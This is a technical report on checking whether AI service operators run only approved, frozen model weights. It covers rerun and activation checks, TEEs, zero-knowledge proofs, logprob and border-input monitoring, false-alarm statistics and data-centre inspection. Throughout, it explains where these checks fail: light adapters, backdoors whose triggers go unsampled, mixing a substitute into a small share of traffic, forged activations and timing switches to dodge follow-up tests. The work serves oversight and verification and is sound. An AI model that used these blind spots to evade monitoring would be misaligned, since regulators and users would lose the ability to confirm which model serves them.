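These batches combined tokens from many answers, all from the same altered setup. An operator who used the unapproved model for one answer in a hundred would be much harder to catch this way, because the other 99 would dilute the average. The checker would have to score each answer separately, and an ordinary answer may be only a few hundred tokens long.

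A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The operator's server also records activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. Each token has thousands of them, so the server uses a random matrix to compress them into a few numbers (2, 8 or 32 in the experiments). A verifier does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two results. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

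However, Activation-DiFR can't show that the approved version wrote the text. An operator could write an answer with another model, run the approved version over it and record the correct activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that this takes as much computation as honest service, so an operator who wanted to save money would gain nothing. But an operator who wanted to deploy an improved model without waiting for approval might well do it anyway, so the token check matters more under a freezing rule.

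In these experiments, the researchers altered the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, and simulated software bugs. They did not test fine-tuned weights, whether the changes were large or small. A lightly fine-tuned model could agree with the approved version on most questions, perhaps more often than the 8-bit version does. A backdoor would go unnoticed unless the sample included a question that contained its trigger. An answer that fine-tuning had clearly changed should score high, because the approved version would rarely give it, but these experiments do not establish this.

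### Bit-exact reruns

Token-DiFR tolerates rounding differences, so small changes can go undetected. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026), Cankaya argues that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary. The paper distinguishes truly random results from results that depend on unrecorded conditions. Cankaya ran two common serving programs on several types of NVIDIA GPU without special settings. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-identical results, even on different cards of the same type.

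For such a match, the operator has to record five things:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
3. how the server divides the model among GPUs
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom code for the GPU
5. the batch size at every step.

The first four records seldom change, and the fifth is one extra integer per step. If a batch mixes requests the model is still reading with requests it is already answering, the operator must also log which are which and how long each one is. The contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference in any of the experiments. DeepSeek has written software for its V4 models whose results don't depend on batch size, which makes the fifth record unnecessary. An earlier attempt by Thinking Machines Lab slowed the service by about 20%, but DeepSeek claims that its version adds very little overhead.

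The exception is software in which parallel parts of the GPU add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for integer-quantised weights. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave different results on repeated runs with one program for its quantised weights but identical results with another. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied from run to run because of the step that converts its 4-bit weights back to higher precision for the calculation.

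The checker doesn't need the same GPU. H100 and H200 chips gave identical results, as did two variants of the A100, but an A100 and an H100 gave different results. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary CPUs. For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, it reproduced every bit of the internal results on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when they used a widely available set of GPU routines. When they used NVIDIA's own routines, its results still differed from the H100's on short texts. Most of the emulation tests covered parts of the network rather than the whole model.

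To avoid storing all its activations, the operator can store only a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token, which depend on the whole computation before them. If the trusted copy produces the same hash, the weights, the input and the recorded conditions were almost certainly correct.

This would be a much better test for small fine-tuning changes, because it allows no tolerance that could mask them. Cankaya varied the hardware and software but did not fine-tune the weights, so this is an inference, though a strong one. If an operator logged the wrong batch size, the result would look the same as an altered model. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA GPUs and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya expects that it can be extended to other GPUs and to these models. A service that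 also runs on other makers' chips would need equivalent work for each.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a share *p* of the answers came from an unapproved model, and each check on such an answer has a probability *q* of detecting it. The chance that *k* random checks catch at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*·*q*)ᵏ

If 1% of answers came from the unapproved model and each check is decisive (*q* = 1), 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The number of answers that the service produces hardly matters, so a service with a billion answers a day needs no more checks than one with a million. Weaker checks reduce the chance quickly:

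| Share of unapproved answers that a check recognises | Chance of a catch in 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in 10 | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in 100 | 3% | 29,956 |

The table assumes no false alarms. If the check also flagged one honest answer in a hundred, a compliant operator would have the same 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 checks, so a single flag would prove nothing. To keep the risk of accusing a compliant operator below 5%, the checker would have to require seven flags before making an accusation. An operator who used the unapproved model for 1% of its answers would reach seven only about 39% of the time, even if the check flagged every such answer. It would therefore be sensible to use a quick test such as Token-DiFR first, then rerun the flagged answers bit for bit.

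Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. Checking a daily sample of that size would take at least 30 ordinary CPUs for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, if conversations average 6,000 tokens. Checking ten times as many conversations, each of 100,000 tokens, would take at least 2,750 CPUs.

Random sampling is poorly suited to detecting rare, targeted use of another model. If an operator used another model for only one answer in a million, perhaps for a few selected users, the checker would need about three million decisive checks for a 95% chance of finding one of those answers.

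### Where the trusted copy can sit

All these methods need a copy of the approved weights. Karvonen and colleagues state that outsiders cannot use their method on closed models, so a regulator who is not allowed to see the weights has to have another person or system run the approved copy.

The operator could place a copy of the weights in escrow with a neutral institution, which would compare the copy's hash with the register, run the sample and report the results. The regulator would have to trust the institution's staff. The operator would have to trust its security, because thieves could steal the weights from one more place, a risk that a company might accept but an army probably would not.

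Testing in a sealed room at the operator's site would keep the weights where they already are. The regulator and the operator would inspect the computers together, install the approved version, disconnect the room from every network and lock it. Records would go in, and only "match" or "mismatch" would come out. Three hundred results would carry only 300 bits, too few to leak a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, which takes up 128 billion bits. The operator controls the building between inspections, so the regulator would depend on its own seals and cameras. With Cankaya's emulator, the room could contain ordinary computers instead of the latest GPUs, which would make it easier to inspect.

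A TEE protects the trusted copy with a processor's isolation instead of locks. The copy would run in an attested environment, as in the earlier sections, and sign its results. Only the sample would have to run there, so the operator would not need to rebuild its whole service.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that splits a model into blocks of consecutive layers because large models often don't fit into a CPU's protected memory. While the ordinary GPUs produce an answer, the server records the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the checker. The checker later picks a block, and a TEE at the operator's site loads that block's weights, checks them against the published hashes, recomputes the block from the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. Because each block's output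 is the next block's input, an operator could not invent each block's records separately.

If the operator used a completely different model, testing nearly any block would reveal it. Fine-tuning, however, can be confined to a few layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four. If the operator had altered one block and the checker tested one block per answer, each check on an unapproved answer would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing the altered block. With 1% of answers affected, the checker would need about 2,400 checks instead of 300.

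The recorded activations take up a lot of space. With nine boundaries and 4,096 32-bit numbers per token at each boundary, a 1,000-token answer takes about 147 megabytes, and a million such answers take about 147 terabytes. The operator can save some of the activations and recompute the others.

AFTUNE also has to tolerate rounding differences between the GPUs and the TEE. At 16 bits, Jin and colleagues found that these differences could be as large as the changes in activations an attacker would need to alter the answer. The attacker would have to calculate those changes while the user waited, which is difficult but not impossible. At 32 bits the rounding errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, so the researchers recommend checking answers at 32 bits or more. That would double the memory for a model served at 16 bits. Since both AFTUNE's TEE and Cankaya's emulator run on CPUs,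 a better solution might be to run the emulator inside the TEE and require an exact match.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker needs no trusted copy at all. The operator first publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *W*. For a question *x* with the answer *y*, it then produces a proof that it knows weights satisfying both

Commit(*W*) = *C* and Model(*W*, *x*) = *y*

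The checker verifies the proof using only *C*, *x* and *y*, and learns nothing else about *W*. If the authority registered *C* when it approved the model, a valid proof shows that the approved weights produce this answer to this question. The security rests on mathematics, so the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker, an escrow agent or a lock.

The proof has to cover every operation in the model. Most of the work is multiplying large matrices. The checker tests an equivalent equation at random points instead of recomputing each product, and an incorrect product would almost certainly fail this test. For operations that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Checking is fast, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

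Early proof systems were too slow for routine use. The zkLLM system (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a later general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion. At zkLLM's speed, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens one token at a time would take more than 18 days. Proving a single pass over the finished text could avoid much of that time, but the proof would also have to show that the server picked each token correctly.

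A more recent system produces proofs in minutes. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, tested it on reward models (models that score other models' answers) with one to eight billion weights. For inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Even at the slowest speed, producing 300 sampled proofs would take about 17 hours on the test equipment. If proof time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model 100 times as large would need almost six hours per proof, and 300 proofs would take about 72 days unless many machines shared the work.

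These figures come from models that return a single score, so they would be higher for a chat model. The system also works with integers instead of the usual rounded fractions, which changes the model slightly. The converted versions agreed with the originals on 93.5 to 99% of comparisons between two answers. A proof about the converted model doesn't quite apply to the original, so the operator would have to serve the converted version, or the authority would have to decide how much disagreement to allow.

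VRMaaS ties each proof to a particular request, model and configuration. For comparison, Liao and colleagues wrapped an ordinary proof, and it stayed valid after they changed details of the request or the service around it. A regulator should require the stronger binding, because otherwise an operator could attach one valid proof to other requests. The commitment to the weights also differs from the Merkle root that an attested server reports, so the authority would need evidence that both describe the same weights, such as the signed pair of hashes that PAL\*M produces in a TEE.

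### Faster proofs with weaker guarantees

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the time for producing a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The operator commits to the weights in advance and, for each answer, to the list of all activations, using Merkle trees. The checker picks a random number in the model's output and asks for everything that went into it, namely the activations that fed into it and the weights that connected them. It then verifies

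*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ·*a*ᵢ)

where *a*ⱼ is the chosen activation, the *a*ᵢ are the activations that fed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of those earlier activations at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input. An operator who ran another model has activations that don't fit the approved weights, so some check along the path should fail.

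In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test by Anchuri and colleagues caught every substitute model that behaved very differently from the approved one. It also caught the several kinds of forged activations they tried. But their formal guarantee covers only an operator who runs a substitute model whose behaviour differs substantially from the approved model's. A light fine-tune, which is the harder case for a freezing rule, falls outside the guarantee because its behaviour may hardly differ. Protecting large language models against an operator who may forge the activations in any way remains an open problem.

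This protocol also reveals weights. In a simple layer with 4,096 neurons, each with 4,096 incoming weights, each audit shows the checker all of one neuron's weights. After 4,096 audits of randomly chosen neurons, the checker would have seen about 63% of the layer's weights. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero-knowledge protection, which would slow the proofs, but they expect them to remain much faster than full proofs. Without it, an operator with secret weights could allow only a limited number of audits.

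They also describe a protocol for two servers that both run the model, at least one of them honestly. If the servers disagree, the checker can narrow the dispute to a single step, and the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the model's size. An escrow agent could run the second server. The checker would then need to recompute only the disputed step, but would have to be sure that the operator and the agent were not colluding.

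## Monitoring the public interface without the operator's help

Most of the methods described so far need something from the operator, such as an attested server, stored records or a copy of the weights in a sealed room. An outsider with only a customer account can still send a service the same questions month after month and check whether the answers change. If the model is open, the outsider can also run the published weights and compare the service with them. If it is closed, the outsider can compare the service only with its own past answers, which can reveal a change but cannot identify the model.

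Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the checker has to collect many of them at two times and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

### One letter in, one token out

Some interfaces return log probabilities (logprobs) along with the text. For each position in the answer, they list the likeliest tokens, usually between five and twenty, with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means a probability of one half. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers in a method called logprob tracking:

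1. The checker sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output with its logprobs, and repeats the request, for example ten times.
2. At a later date, the checker does the same again.
3. The checker lists every token that appears in any of the responses. If a response omits one of them, the checker fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
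4. For each token, the checker averages the logprobs within each collection and then computes

   *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

   where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens.
5. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce such a large *S*.

Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the early responses and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the later ones. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so their average, *S*, is 0.14. For the permutation test, the checker pools all twenty responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and computes *S* again, repeating this many times. If only 4 of 10,000 random splits give an *S* of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.0004, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

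Fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, so they also slightly shift the output probabilities for unrelated prompts. A reply to the letter "x" could therefore reveal a change in the model's legal advice, for instance. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens and found that the longest performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

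### TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some versions, with or without an adapter, for 1 to 512 steps on one conversation at a time. In others they deleted between a thousandth of the weights and all of them, or added random noise to the weights. They mixed their test prompts with other people's conversations to imitate traffic on a busy server.

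They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only the text of the answers. One scores the model on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced as model equality testing, compares the wording of longer answers. The table gives the AUC (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect test).

| Method | Average AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
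|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and cover one response to each prompt every hour. A test uses ten responses from each period, so collecting all ten every hour would cost ten times as much. For logprob tracking, that is still only $1.40 a year.

The top two methods are closer in accuracy than the table suggests, because their margins of error overlap. But logprob tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra questions worked reliably only when a sixteenth were deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

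All three methods had trouble detecting adapters, which matters because modifying a model with an adapter takes little compute. The adapters in TinyChange changed the model very little. With the smallest adapter, 256 training steps changed the weights about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who wanted an adapter to alter the model's behaviour noticeably would probably train it harder, which should make it easier to detect, but the benchmark did not include such adapters.

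### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints run by 10 providers and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a suspected change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total years observed |
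|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the strict rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

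Checking compliance with a rule that freezes a model's weights requires comparing its current answers with those from the date of approval. If an operator moved 1% of its traffic to new weights each day, a comparison of neighbouring days might never raise an alarm, because each day's answers would look almost the same as the previous day's. A comparison with the approval date would show the accumulated difference.

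The method also works only if the interface returns logprobs, and most interfaces do not. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models from more than 60 companies. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, including all of xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. An operator can also make the requests more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

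Operators have a legitimate reason to withhold logprobs, because researchers have used them to work out the internal dimensions of closed models and to recover one layer of their weights. If a regulator required logprobs from a secret model, the operator would have to reveal a little of the information the rule is supposed to let it keep secret.

### When the interface returns only text

Model equality testing works with any service. The checker collects several answers to each prompt from two sources and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. Suppose that two answers from the first source agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the second source also agree in 12, and one from each agree in only 9. The statistic is

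12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should agree about as often as two from the same source, and the result should be close to zero. A permutation test again shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Unlike Token-DiFR, this method does not require the two sources to share a random seed.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each and allowed false alarms in 5% of tests. In the median case, the test caught a quantised or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. It also caught models fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints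 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

Later results have been less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually closer to 5%. It also reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software, which could lead a checker to accuse an honest operator.

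System prompts cause a similar problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five unchanged models. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and another text-based test did so in 53%. Their own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. A system prompt seldom affects this choice, and the test gave false alarms in 7% of cases.

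When a changed system prompt sets off a text-based test, the alarm is false only if the rule covers the weights alone. In that case, a checker could also test the model's choice of tools, and no change there would suggest that the prompt had changed rather than the weights. The tool test would be a poor substitute for the text-based tests, though. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models that Wang and colleagues compared, but these were separately released models, which differ far more than an approved model and a lightly fine-tuned copy.

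### Prompts on a knife edge

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect small changes to a model from single output tokens, without logprobs. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output.

If a prompt's top two tokens are tied, sampling at low temperature can reveal very small changes to the weights. When two tokens have scores that differ by *d*, the model at temperature *T* picks the higher-scoring one *e*^(*d*/*T*) times as often as the other. Suppose that fine-tuning breaks a tie by *d* = 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds go from 1 : 1 to about 1.01 : 1, which nobody would notice in a few answers. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 : 1, so a service that used to give each of two answers about half the time now almost always gives the same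 one. A prompt with a clear favourite is a poor test at low temperature, since small changes almost never dislodge the favourite.

B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. The checker then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and each later check uses three answers per input. On an enlarged version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

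The researchers searched 131 endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them and five or more on 69%. In an earlier search, they found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own interface, but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests. Because results can differ between interfaces to the same model, a checker needs a separate baseline for each one.

They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that on 29 January the provider had started sending requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Because the whole model was replaced, this match confirms that the method can detect large changes in practice, but it doesn't show whether the method can detect small ones.

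### Nine false alarms a year

Frequent checks create a problem of their own. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the expected number of false alarms is

8,760 × 0.001 ≈ 9 per endpoint per year.

At this rate, monitoring 189 endpoints would produce about 1,660 false alarms a year. The field study found only 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so even a test that caught every real change would raise roughly ten false alarms for each one.

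A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it requires larger samples. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%, each test would need a threshold of about 0.05 ÷ 8,760, or 0.000006. Twenty responses can form two groups of ten in only 184,756 ways, and swapping the two groups gives the same *S*, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 184,756, or about 0.000011. At that threshold, a checker with ten responses from each period could never raise an alarm, however much the model had changed.

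A follow-up test works better. After each alarm, the checker collects fresh responses and tests again at the same 0.1% threshold. Of nine false alarms, only

8.76 × 0.001 ≈ 0.009

would survive, which is one per endpoint in about 114 years, or fewer than two a year across 189 endpoints. The checker pays for only about nine extra tests per endpoint each year. A real change will usually still be there when the follow-up runs, and if the follow-up misses it, the next hourly test offers another chance.

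This calculation assumes that the first alarm happened by chance. If an unusually busy server caused it, a follow-up ten minutes later could fail for the same reason, so the checker should spread the new requests over a day or more. But an operator who switches to a cheaper model for two hours every evening could then pass the follow-up. The checker should therefore keep a list of unconfirmed alarms and see whether they cluster at certain hours.

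Another solution is to accumulate evidence over time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains how to do this with "e-values". The checker converts each test result into a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, and multiplies these numbers together. The running product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on a change at fair odds. If there is no change, the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. If there is a change, the winnings grow and eventually pass $1,000.

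*Who Drifted* (2026) compared monitoring methods in a related setting, systems in which one AI model grades another's answers. A common test with no correction for repeated use raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged systems in one dataset and 67% in another, while the method based on e-values did so on about 3%.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use e-values in a tool called Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with a baseline. In controlled tests with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a quantised model and new serving software at the next check, and raised one alarm for each change. It took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. Subtle changes take longer to detect, but the delay hardly matters to a regulator looking for an unapproved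 model that stays in service for months.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not show whether the weights, the prompt, the software or the hardware changed. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed moving the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At Chutes, logprob tracking found an endpoint whose tokens had changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Neither change would breach a rule that freezes only the weights. Some services change so often that alarms mean little. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one model at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer.

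Silence is even harder to interpret. Besides a light adapter or a backdoor that the prompts never trigger, a checker can easily miss a model that answers only some of the requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes this as a mixture

*Q* = (1 − ε)·*P* + ε·*R*

where *P* stands for the answers of the advertised model, *R* for those of the substitute, and ε for the substitute's share of requests. If ε is 1%, a set of ten responses has only about a 10% chance of including even one from the substitute, and one unusual response in ten would rarely be enough for an alarm. An operator might also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones.

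Monitoring also cannot detect changes made before it began. If the operator changes the weights two weeks after approval and a checker collects the first answers two weeks later, the baseline will come from the unapproved model, and later checks will not reveal the change. The authority should collect the baseline from the public interface on the day of approval. It should include many answers, because an unrepresentative baseline would distort every later comparison. If the service is attested, the authority can collect the baseline while the servers report the registered hash, which ties the baseline to the approved weights.

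Stability Monitor adopts a new baseline after every alarm. This suits customers who want to know about the next change, but under a freezing rule it would make an unapproved model the new baseline. The authority should keep the original baseline and replace it only when other evidence, such as attestation or re-execution, shows that the weights are the same and something else caused the alarm.

### From an alarm to an inspection

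*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists auditing, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses to an alarm. Under a freezing rule, suspension would be too drastic, because a hardware repair could explain the alarm. It would be better to first ask the operator for its log of changes to the prompt, settings and code. If the log has an entry for the right date and the attested hash of the weights still matches the registered one, the authority can close the case and record a new baseline.

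If the log has no such entry, the authority can use the date of the alarm to choose which answers to rerun. Suppose an operator ran an unapproved model for a single day. If the authority reran 300 answers chosen at random from the whole year, it would have only about a 56% chance of including one from that day. If the monitoring had flagged the right day, the authority could rerun answers from that day alone, and the first would expose the change, assuming each rerun is decisive.

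## Finding other copies and trusting the site

An inspector who visits a data centre can check only the servers the operator shows them, so a server in the next hall or in another country could run a different version of the model unnoticed. The inspector needs a list of every server that could answer users and a way to tell whether the list is complete.

Attestation also assumes that nobody tampers physically with the machine, but here the party under inspection often owns the building.

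### Twenty unapproved servers among 2,000

Suppose an operator runs 2,000 servers and has loaded an unapproved version onto 20 of them. An inspector picks 150 at random and checks each one. The first unapproved server escapes if it is among the 1,850 that the inspector did not pick. If it escapes, the second has 1,849 chances in 1,999 of escaping too, and so on. The chance of missing all 20 is

1850/2000 × 1849/1999 × … × 1831/1981 ≈ 0.21

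The inspector therefore finds at least one with a probability of about 79%. With 300 checks, the probability rises to about 96%.

| Unapproved servers among 2,000 | 150 checks | 300 checks | 600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 56% | 83% |
| 20 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As with sampled answers, the number of checks needed depends on the share of unapproved servers and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 200 of 20,000 servers were unapproved, 300 checks would still find one about 95% of the time. But an operator who kept a special model on a single server in a fleet of 2,000 would probably go undetected, because the inspector would have to check 1,900 servers for a 95% chance of finding it.

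The inspector has to choose the servers and announce the choice at the last moment. With an hour's notice, the operator could load the approved version onto any sampled server that was running a different one. The inspector could ask all 150 servers for fresh attestation reports at the same time, and look more closely at any that had restarted shortly before. Two surprise visits of 150 checks each would give about the same 96% chance of catching at least one of the 20 unapproved servers as one visit of 300, if the operator left those servers alone between visits.

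These figures assume that the 20 servers are on the inspector's list. If the operator instead owns 2,020 servers, lists only 2,000, and runs the approved version on all of those, the inspector could check every listed server and find nothing.

### Where the inventory comes from

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for undeclared computing into confirming that known data centres do only their declared work and looking for undeclared ones. Their study is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They point out that a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Thorough attestation of known servers therefore achieves little if nobody looks for others.

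Chip counts are a good place to start, because few companies make the most powerful AI chips and each chip has to be sold and delivered. A list of 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each accounts for 16,000 GPUs. If the suppliers' records show 16,400 delivered to the operator, 400 are missing from the list, enough for 50 more servers. Some may be spares, and others may have failed or gone to another owner, but the operator should be able to account for each by its serial number.

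Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, with exemptions for people who own only a few. Chips already in use are harder to trace. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Purchase records also don't cover rented chips, so cloud companies would have to declare their large customers.

Counting chips does not show what each one is doing. A developer barred from changing its deployed weights still needs thousands of GPUs to train and test the next version, so an inspector will find many unapproved weights that break no rule. The inspector needs to know whether any server holding those weights answers users. If the operator routes all requests through a few gateways, the inspector can check this by comparing the gateways' logs with the list of approved servers.

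Billing provides a separate check. If customers paid for 500 billion tokens in a month but the approved servers' signed records add up to 490 billion, the operator has to explain where the other 10 billion came from. Free accounts and internal use do not appear on bills, so the checker would need the gateways' counts for those.

Answers collected from users are also useful because they do not depend on the server list. If 20 of 2,000 equally loaded servers run an unapproved version, they produce 1% of the answers, and 300 decisive re-executions would probably expose the unapproved version, even if the 20 servers are in an undisclosed building. This does not work for a model that only the operator's own staff or an army uses, since the public never receives its answers.

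To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite and infrared images, information from suppliers of specialised equipment, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites. They borrow another method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might talk. Operators who spread the work over many small sites would be harder to find.

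### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for international agreements. Each layer is meant to be sufficient on its own, so that verification still works if one fails.

The first layer is security features inside the AI chips. One proposal is for a chip's basic software to sign a certificate for every job, in a way that stops the operator from skipping or deleting one. Under a freezing rule, this would turn an inventory of chips into a record of every model that ran on them. Another possibility is chips that refuse to run prohibited work, which would stop even a hidden server from using an unapproved version.

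Both ideas require more secure hardware than manufacturers now sell. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that, in 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chips that can refuse work also give someone the power to shut down another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

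The second layer is network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. The checker compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers could add some kinds of taps to existing data centres, but tapping every connection between GPUs would mean redesigning the hardware next to the GPUs. Taps are useful only if the data are unencrypted or the checker has the key. In confidential mode, the newest GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, so an authority that wanted both attestation and taps would have to decide who gets the keys.

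Analog sensors, the third layer, measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The checker uses these measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did and whether the declared work accounts for it. This could reveal a second job running on declared servers. It would probably not reveal that the operator had replaced the approved version with a fine-tuned copy, because a copy of the same size needs the same amount of computing. Baker and colleagues therefore combine the sensors with re-execution. The estimates have wide margins of error, and narrowing them might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

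The other three layers rely on people. The fourth, whistleblower programmes, would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the checkers regularly, and might reward reports that prove correct. The fifth is interviews, in which employees might unintentionally reveal a violation, for example by contradicting each other. The questions would have to stay within an agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

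These layers work best when a violation needs many accomplices. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Training an unapproved version would require many such people to stay silent, but loading it onto 20 servers might take only a few engineers. Automation may reduce that number further.

National intelligence is the sixth layer, and it can work without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. A regulator supervising a domestic company would normally use its legal powers to demand records instead.

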